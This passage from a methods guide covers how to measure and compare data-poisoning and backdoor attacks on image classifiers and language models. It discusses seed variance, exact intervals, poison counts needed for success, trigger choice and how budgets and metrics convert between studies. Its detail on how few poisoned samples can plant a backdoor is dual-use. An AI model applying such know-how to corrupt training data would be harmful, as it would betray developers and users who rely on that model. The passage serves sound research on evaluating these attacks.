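Huang and colleagues separated the variation that comes from making the poison from the variation that comes from training, using one target, a photograph of a bird. They made six sets of 500 poison samples with different random seeds and trained 300 models on each set. The six distributions of results overlapped almost perfectly, and about half of the models trained on each set misclassified the bird. Nearly all the variation therefore came from training. However, all six sets used the same 500 dog pictures as raw material, so the test doesn't measure how much the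 choice of pictures affects the results.

The choice of poison samples can matter with text. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three different samples of poison for each of 48 combinations of model and attack. The median standard error across samples was 5.1 points, but a few combinations varied far more, including one with an average of 63.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The paper attributes this variation to the wording of the few poison examples that happened to be included.

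Variation also depends on the poison count. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports retraining image classifiers with five seeds, and the success rate varied by less than 0.5 points for three of four backdoor attacks. But 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%) were poisoned, which is probably far more than the attacks required. Near the required count, the same attack can succeed with one seed and fail with another.

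Lelle measured this directly. A first series with one seed gave 1.7% success at 10 poison samples and 100% at 25, which looks like a sudden jump. He then trained three models at every count from 15 to 24:

| Poison count | Average success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
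| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

The increase turned out to be gradual rather than sudden. The drop at 22 poison samples is almost certainly noise, since nothing suggests that adding one more sample would weaken the attack. The table can't show where the noise comes from, because Lelle used a single seed to set the choice of poisoned examples, the initial parameters and the order of the data. Using a separate seed for each would have required no extra compute. An experimenter could then keep the poison fixed while changing the training seed, or change the poison while keeping the training seed fixed.

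### Why more test prompts do not replace more models

Running a test prompt takes much less compute than training a model, so experimenters may test one model thoroughly rather than train several. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average success rate, assuming that success rates across models have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error |
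|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 100 | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 30 | 6.9 points |

Testing one poisoned model on 10,000 prompts shows almost exactly how often that model misbehaves, but not how often another model trained with the same attack would. Testing ten models on 30 different prompts each gives a much better estimate of the attack's average effect. Models are usually all tested on the same prompts, though, and then adding models doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts, so 30 prompts are too few.

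Lelle's result at 22 poison samples shows how little three models can establish. The rounding of his figures implies that he divided by three when calculating the variance. Dividing by two, as is usual, raises the standard deviation from 21.7 to 26.6 points and gives a standard error of about 15 points. A 95% interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual two, because three runs estimate the spread so poorly. For Lelle's result, the interval would run from about 3% to above 100%.

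### Intervals for a few trials

When each trial either succeeds or fails, the success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of independent trials. This is the formula for a benchmark score, with trials in place of questions. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 trials and 16 for 10. The formula is unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. After three successes in three trials, for example, it gives an error of zero, even though a fourth trial could fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided this by using p = 1/2 whenever there were fewer than five successes or failures, which gives a deliberately wide error.

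An exact interval is better. For x successes in N trials, the lower limit is the true rate at which x or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. If all N trials succeed, the lower limit solves p^N = 0.025. For three trials,

p = 0.025^(1/3) = 0.29

so three successes in three runs are compatible with an attack that fails 71% of the time.

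| Successes | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |

To put the lower limit above 90%, an experimenter would need 36 successes in a row.

Souly and colleagues trained only three models per configuration in their pretraining experiments, but they had eight configurations of model and dataset size, and with 250 documents the attack worked in all of them. If the chance of success is the same in each, that makes 24 successes in 24 runs and a lower limit of 86% on the success rate. The perplexity increases also ended far above the threshold for success, which a count of successes doesn't reflect. The 86% limit covers only variation between training runs, because all 24 models had the same trigger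 and those of different sizes seem to have trained on the same poisoned documents.

### Several runs on the same target

Trials that share a target are not independent. If one photograph is easy to attack, most models trained against it will fail in the same way, and each further model adds less information. With T targets and m runs for each, the effective number of independent trials is

N_eff = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

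where ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same target. It equals the variance of the targets' true success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. If those rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ρ would be 1/3. At ρ = 0.5, many targets would almost always succeed or almost always fail.

The next table divides 100 training runs in different ways, with ρ = 0.5 and an average success rate of 50%.

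| Targets | Runs per target | Effective trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 67 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 5 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 11.7 points |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 35.5 points |

Ten targets with ten seeds each give about as much information as 18 independent trials. Even unlimited seeds would raise the equivalent number of trials only to T/ρ, or 20.

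The main MetaPoison experiments used ten targets and six seeds per target. One experiment had a success rate of 72%. If its 60 trials were independent, the standard error would be 5.8 points. If the correlation between runs on the same target is ρ = 1/3, the effective number of trials is 22.5 and the standard error is 9.5 points. The 5.8-point figure is right only for a claim about those ten photographs, because any broader claim treats them as a sample of possible targets.

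### Averages, medians and ranges

Schwarzschild and colleagues report averages with standard errors, usually from 100 trials. The papers that introduced feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor used 30, 50 and 10 trials, respectively. Schwarzschild and colleagues also used fewer trials in some of their benchmark's tests. The printed errors imply only about 50 trials for three of the four attacks in the dataset-size test, and the test that needed the most compute used 25. In the 25-trial test, one attack succeeded 44% of the time and another 32%, but the standard error of the difference is 13.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that the first attack is better.

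Language model experiments use far fewer runs. Souly and colleagues plot the average of three seeds for pretraining, with a shaded band from the lowest to the highest. Hu and colleagues also report the average and range of three seeds. The range shows the spread, but readers may mistake it for a confidence interval. A fourth run from the same distribution would fall outside the range of the first three half the time. The range also tends to widen as runs are added, so an attack with a wide range over ten runs can be more stable than one with a narrow range over three.

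A range at least shows the failed runs that a median can hide. If five runs reach 97%, 96%, 95%, 3% and 1%, the median is 95% and the average is 58%. In Lelle's Llama experiment, two runs reached about 97% and 90% and the third reached 30%, so the median is 90% and the average is 72%.

Medians also distort the dose-response curve. Suppose each run either works or fails completely. The median of five looks like a success whenever at least three runs work:

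| Share of runs that work | Chance that the median of five shows success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

The transition therefore looks steeper than it is, and an experimenter who wants the count at which 80% of runs work will tend to choose one that is too low. Souly and colleagues avoid misleading readers about Llama by plotting every run beside the medians of five runs. They also mention a median of five in a caption for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, but in the appendix they describe only one to three runs per point. With so few runs, it is best to report every value.

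### Dividing a fixed compute budget

The best division depends on what a new target costs. Let c_T be the cost of preparing a target and its poison, and c_S the cost of training one model. For a fixed total cost, the average success rate is most precise with

m = √((c_T/c_S) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

runs per target. Huang and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours to make 500 poison samples for one target. If training a model took 40 minutes, the ratio of costs would be 9, and with ρ = 0.5 the best choice would be three runs per target. For most language model backdoors, a new trigger costs almost nothing compared with a training run. The formula then gives less than one, so each run should have its own trigger.

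Comparisons between conditions need the same targets in each. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave every attack in their benchmark the same random list of targets, so that no attack could score better by getting easier images. If a target is equally easy or hard under both conditions, its effect cancels in the difference. With ρ = 0.5 and one run per target, using the same targets halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of runs would. The same applies when comparing poison counts or dataset sizes.

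An experimenter who can afford 60 fine-tuning runs and wants the required count for a backdoor could divide them like this:

| Runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 6 | One run at each of six widely spaced poison counts, to find the transition |
| 40 | Ten triggers at each of four counts within the transition |
| 10 | A second seed for each trigger, at the count where success is closest to 50% |
| 4 | Clean control models |

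The ten repeats make it possible to estimate ρ, which can't be done with one run per trigger. As with the controls, most of the runs are at counts where the result is uncertain. Souly and colleagues similarly added a third GPT-3.5-turbo run at the counts with the most variation. Adding runs this way is sound if every run stays in the results, but adding them until the average looks right will bias the average.

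In pretraining, even three runs per configuration may strain the compute budget. Giving each run a different trigger, poison set and seed takes no more compute than changing the seed alone, and the spread in results then reflects all three sources of variation. However, the runs cannot show which source caused a difference between them. The same three combinations should be used at every model size.

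### Fixing the target rule in advance

Before training the first model, the experimenter should write down how she will choose targets. Huang and colleagues took the first pictures of each class in the test set, and Schwarzschild and colleagues drew theirs with a published random seed. Either rule prevents her from choosing targets based on results. The random draw is safer, because the order of a dataset may not be random. For a language model, a seeded program can draw triggers and prompts from a list of candidates. The rule should also cover the number of runs and any exclusions, such as pictures that a clean model already misclassifies.

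Averaging over random triggers may understate the danger of a backdoor, because a real attacker can pick whichever trigger works best. This is less of a concern for triggerless attacks, where the attacker usually cares about one particular input. To measure the attacker's best case without bias, an experimenter can try many triggers, choose the most successful, and then train new models with it. The success rate should come from the new models alone, because the chosen trigger may have done well in the first round partly by luck.

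## Comparing published results that use different units and metrics

Summaries of the field often list poisoning results side by side even though the results measure different things. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites three in one paragraph: 250 documents can plant a backdoor, about $60 buys control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, and five documents per question make another attack succeed more than 90% of the time. These numbers can't be converted into one another. The 250 documents are an amount that worked in an attack. The $60 is the price of controlling some of the data, whether or not an attack needs that much. The five documents go into a database that the model consults while answering, not into a training set.

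Results from training experiments are easier to reconcile, provided that the reader converts the budget and the success rate separately.

### Six studies on one footing

Four of the six studies compared here date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the numbers describe older models, but later papers still cite them. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) made instruction-following models classify negative texts as positive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) poisoned pretraining data and then turned the models into chat assistants. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on three kinds of harmful data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned preference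 data, in which each sample pairs a better and a worse reply to the same request.

The two newer studies are the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues and *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), which describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. In the tables, a dash means that the value can't be worked out from the rest of the row.

| Study | Published budget | Poison count | Poison tokens | Rate | Exposures |
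|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 samples | 100 | – | – | 300 to 600 when the effect appeared |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of tokens, lowered to 0.001% for one attack | not stated | 100 million, lowered to 1 million | 0.1%, lowered to 0.001% | – |
| Bowen and colleagues | 0.5% to 2% of 5,000 samples | 25 to 100 | – | 0.5% to 2% | 125 to 500 |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of preference pairs | about 4,800 | – | 3% | – |
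| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | 250 |
| Wen and colleagues | 90 samples | 90 | – | 2.9% | 270 |

Some of these conversions need an assumption. The count for Fu and colleagues assumes that they used the whole public training set of about 161,000 pairs. The rate for Wen and colleagues assumes that they added the 90 samples to their usual 3,000 clean ones. They describe their default of 300 poison samples and 3,000 clean ones as a 10% poisoning rate, but 300 is only 9.1% of the 3,300 samples in the training set. If q is the ratio of poison to clean samples, the poisoning rate is

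r = q/(1 + q)

The difference is small here, but a ratio of 50% is a rate of only 33%.

A budget reported as a share of tokens also doesn't show how often the same examples repeat. For an attack on a model's beliefs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons, such as which of two brands is better, for a total of 4,000 distinct dialogues. If these average 50 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows 2 million exposures, so the model sees each dialogue about 500 times.

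Four of the six rows have between 125 and 600 exposures, but the researchers chose most of these budgets, so the range doesn't show how many exposures attacks generally need. Other attacks need far more. The tool-calling backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied became reliable at about 1,000 poison samples and two passes, or 2,000 exposures.

The measures of success have even less in common than the budgets:

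| Study | Metric | Level called success | Runs | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Share of negative texts classified as positive | – | no error bars | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of replies with perplexity above 100, for the gibberish attack | a measurable effect after later training | one per setting | model trained without poison |
| Bowen and colleagues | Rise in a judge's score from 0 to 1 | none set | 24 models, four rates each | same model before fine-tuning |
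| Fu and colleagues | Rise in how often replies name a chosen target | none set | one value per model and target | model trained the same way on clean data |
| Souly and colleagues | Average rise in perplexity | more than 50 | three | same model without the trigger |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of triggered inputs assigned to the attacker's class | none set | not stated | clean model, which scores 25% |

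We infer that Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of settings once, because they planned to release 105 checkpoints, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three training stages. Bowen and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Wan and colleagues for having no error bars.

### From 0.1% to 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues usually poisoned 0.1% of all tokens. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. That is about 620 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but it doesn't show that the earlier attack was 620 times weaker.

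Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.1% budget, but smaller budgets also worked for their gibberish backdoor. Lowering it to 0.01% gave similar results, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. At 0.001%, the factor of 620 shrinks to about 6. They also trained on 100 billion tokens, not 260 billion, so their lowest effective budget was 1 million tokens, only 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents.

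Even 2.4 is not a measured ratio of required budgets, because both teams tested only a few amounts of poison. Zhang and colleagues changed the rate by a factor of ten each time, and Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 documents. Each experiment therefore gives a range that contains the required amount:

| Experiment and unit | Largest amount without clear success | Smallest amount that worked |
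|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, tokens | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, tokens | 168,000 | 420,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, documents | at least 330 | at least 3,300 |
| Souly and colleagues, documents | 100 | 250 |

The document counts for Zhang and colleagues are estimated from the length of their poisoned documents. Each document contained a trigger, some chat formatting and 256 bytes of gibberish. If every token covers at least one byte, a document is unlikely to exceed 300 tokens.

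The two ranges overlap when measured in tokens, since the earlier attack may have needed anywhere from a quarter as many poison tokens as the later one to six times as many. They don't overlap in documents, because the earlier attack needed more than 330 and the later one at most 250. Whether the results agree therefore depends on whether the number of tokens or the number of documents has more effect on the model. An experimenter could test this by varying the length of the poison while keeping the number of documents fixed.

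Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues measured theirs after two more training stages, in which the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. A backdoor may need more poison to survive these stages, so the later test could also explain part of any remaining difference.

The planted behaviour matters at least as much. The jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted mostly didn't survive later training, even though its budget of 0.1% was 100 times the smallest that worked for gibberish output. So 0.1% can't be used as a general measure of how strong pretraining poisoning is.

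### Converting success rates

Success rates from two papers are easiest to compare when both give the rate for a clean model as well as the poisoned one. Wen and colleagues report an average ASR of 91.4% with 90 poison samples. Their inputs were news stories on four topics, and a clean model already assigned 25% of the triggered stories to the attacker's topic. The poison therefore added about 66 percentage points.

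Fu and colleagues report such differences directly. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, poison raised the share of replies that named the attacker's target by an average of 67 points across four targets. The increases are nearly equal, even though the published figures are 91 and 67.

The two results differ again when each increase is expressed as a share of the largest possible increase. Wen and colleagues' attack achieved 89% of a possible 75 points. Fu and colleagues chose targets that a clean model rarely outputs, with a rate below 1% on their fitted curves for the two targets they analysed. The largest possible increase was therefore almost 100 points, and their attack achieved only about 67% of it. Any of these scales can be useful, but a comparison has to use the same one for both studies.

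Some metrics can't be converted into each other. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports two measures for models poisoned through preference data. The models had learned to prefer the attacker's replies when scoring pairs of existing replies, but this preference carried over only partly to the replies they wrote for new prompts. Comparing probabilities is an easier test to pass, because a reply with a probability of 2% beats one with 1% even though the model would write it only about once in 50 attempts. Zhang and colleagues scored their attack on beliefs by such a comparison, so its success rate doesn't measure how often users would see the planted belief.

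Comparing two attacks at the same budget may also require moving one result along its dose-response curve. This can go wrong even within the range that the researchers tested. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency f with which the model named a target. For one target and the model Llama-3-8B, they found

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

which gives a frequency of 4.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, and 79% at 5%. For another target and the same model, the formula was

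ln f = 182.83r − 4.85

This gives impossible frequencies, above 100%, once the rate exceeds 2.7%. The formulas also can't show whether rate or count matters, because the dataset had a fixed size.

### Two results on model size that seem to disagree

Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, although one of their eight model families, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend. Fu and colleagues found no consistent trend. Both teams tested Llama-2. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the average success of the attack that makes a model mention a target fell from 66.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 12.0 at 13 billion.

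The budget unit can't explain the disagreement, because each team used the same dataset and the same amount of poison for every model size. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, used larger datasets for larger models.

The metric could explain part of it. In the test of harmful answers by Bowen and colleagues, the judge's score depends partly on how specific and convincing the answer is. Suppose a small model and a large one both comply with half of all harmful requests, but their harmful answers have average scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The overall scores would be 0.25 and 0.40, although the poison worked equally often. That gap of 0.15 is about what their regression predicts for a tenfold increase in model size, assuming natural logarithms:

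0.063 × ln 10 ≈ 0.145

Naming a company or politician doesn't require that skill. Fu and colleagues also tested an attack that makes replies worse in some respect, such as helpfulness, when the trigger is present. A model that normally writes better replies has more quality to lose, and success in this test rose slightly between the two Llama-2 models, from 20.2 to 24.0 points.

But the metric probably isn't the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues found that larger models misclassified more texts, an error that doesn't depend on writing skill. The rate was 40% for a model with 770 million parameters and nearly 100% for models with 3 and 11 billion. Their other experiment made the same three models produce useless output, and the trend reversed, with the largest model the least susceptible.

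The choice of baseline may also make results harder to compare. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterward, so any change caused by the harmless fine-tuning data counts as an effect of the poison. They also fine-tuned models on data without poison, so they could check for this problem by subtracting those models' scores instead.

The trigger is a more likely reason for the sharp fall in Llama-2. Only one of the three datasets that Bowen and colleagues used has a trigger, and it gave the weakest evidence of a size effect (p = 0.13 after five passes). Fu and colleagues used a single trigger, a common short question, to compare model sizes. In a separate test, they tried eight triggers on two other models with one target. Three of the results, in percentage points, show how much the choice matters:

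| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Common short question | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| Out-of-place command word | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Row of dots | 20.6 | 1.9 |

The larger model was much easier to poison with the short question, the two were almost equally vulnerable with the command word, and the smaller model was easier to poison with the dots. Changing the trigger alone shifted the result for Llama-3-8B by 91 points, more than the 55-point drop between the two Llama-2 models. Another trigger might therefore shrink or reverse that drop. Testing both Llama-2 models with several triggers and seeds would test this.

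A study can also miss an effect of model size because every model is close to 100% success. Wen and colleagues found almost no difference between models of 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Their standard training set had 300 poison samples, but 90 were already enough for 91% success. If larger and smaller models need different numbers of poison samples, the difference would appear only at lower counts.

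### A minimum report

Most of these problems would disappear if papers listed a few more numbers. The following report describes an invented fine-tuning experiment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and training | 8 billion parameters, 2 passes, batches of 32, constant learning rate of 0.00002 |
| Whole training set | 20,000 samples averaging 400 tokens |
| Poison | 120 distinct samples averaging 250 tokens, shuffled into the data |
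| Clean data | Questions answered in English, none containing a trigger |
| Planted behaviour | Answering in French after a trigger phrase |
| One attempt | One reply to one of 400 new prompts, classified by a language-detection program |
| Time of test | End of fine-tuning, with no later training |
| Success level | An average ASR of 80%, fixed in advance |
| Runs | 10 at each poison count, each with its own trigger and seed |
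| ASR with 120 poison samples | Average 83%, 95% interval 75% to 91%, lowest run 61% |
| ASR at other counts | 4% with 30 samples, 38% with 60, 97% with 240 |
| French replies from clean models with the triggers | 1% |
| French replies from poisoned models without a trigger | 0.5% on ordinary prompts, 6% on near-triggers |
| Accuracy on 3,000 ordinary questions | 71.0%, compared with 71.4% for a matched clean model; 90% interval for the difference −1.1 to +0.3 points |

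A reader can use these entries to calculate the units that the researchers didn't choose. The poisoning rate is 120/20,000, or 0.6% of samples. The poison makes up 30,000 of the 8 million training tokens, or 0.375%, and two passes give 240 exposures. The average first reaches 80% between 60 and 120 samples, although the interval at 120 means the required count could be slightly higher.

The entry on clean data is easy to overlook, but clean data can change the result considerably. Wen and colleagues added correctly labelled samples that met their trigger condition. With 20 of these samples, the ASR was 97% or 98% both for a trigger that required one exact input length and for one that accepted any length above a threshold. With 100, it fell to 78% for the exact-length trigger but only to 95% for the threshold trigger. Two experiments with the same poison count could therefore have different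 ASRs because clean samples that meet the trigger condition are more common for one trigger, or because one trigger is less sensitive to them.

### Signs of an incomparable result

Readers can often tell that a result isn't comparable by what the paper leaves out. A percentage budget is hard to convert if the paper doesn't give the dataset's size or say whether the percentage refers to samples or tokens. If researchers claim that an attack needs "only" a certain number of samples but tested no smaller number, their figure is just an upper limit on the number required.

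A count of poisoned samples is unhelpful without the level of success it produced. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to bias a model. To compare that range with the 90 samples used in another attack, a reader would need to know how strong the bias had to be to count as success and whether 100 responses biased the model as much as 500 did.

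An error range is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. Wen and colleagues report 91.43% ± 8.49% for 90 samples but don't state how many runs they did. If 8.49 is the standard deviation across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 21 points in each direction with three runs and about 6 points with ten.

Researchers can sometimes recover information that a paper leaves out. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many poisoned documents they used, but they planned to release code that recreates the poison data exactly. Another researcher could use that code to count the documents and replace the estimate of at least 3,300 with an exact count.
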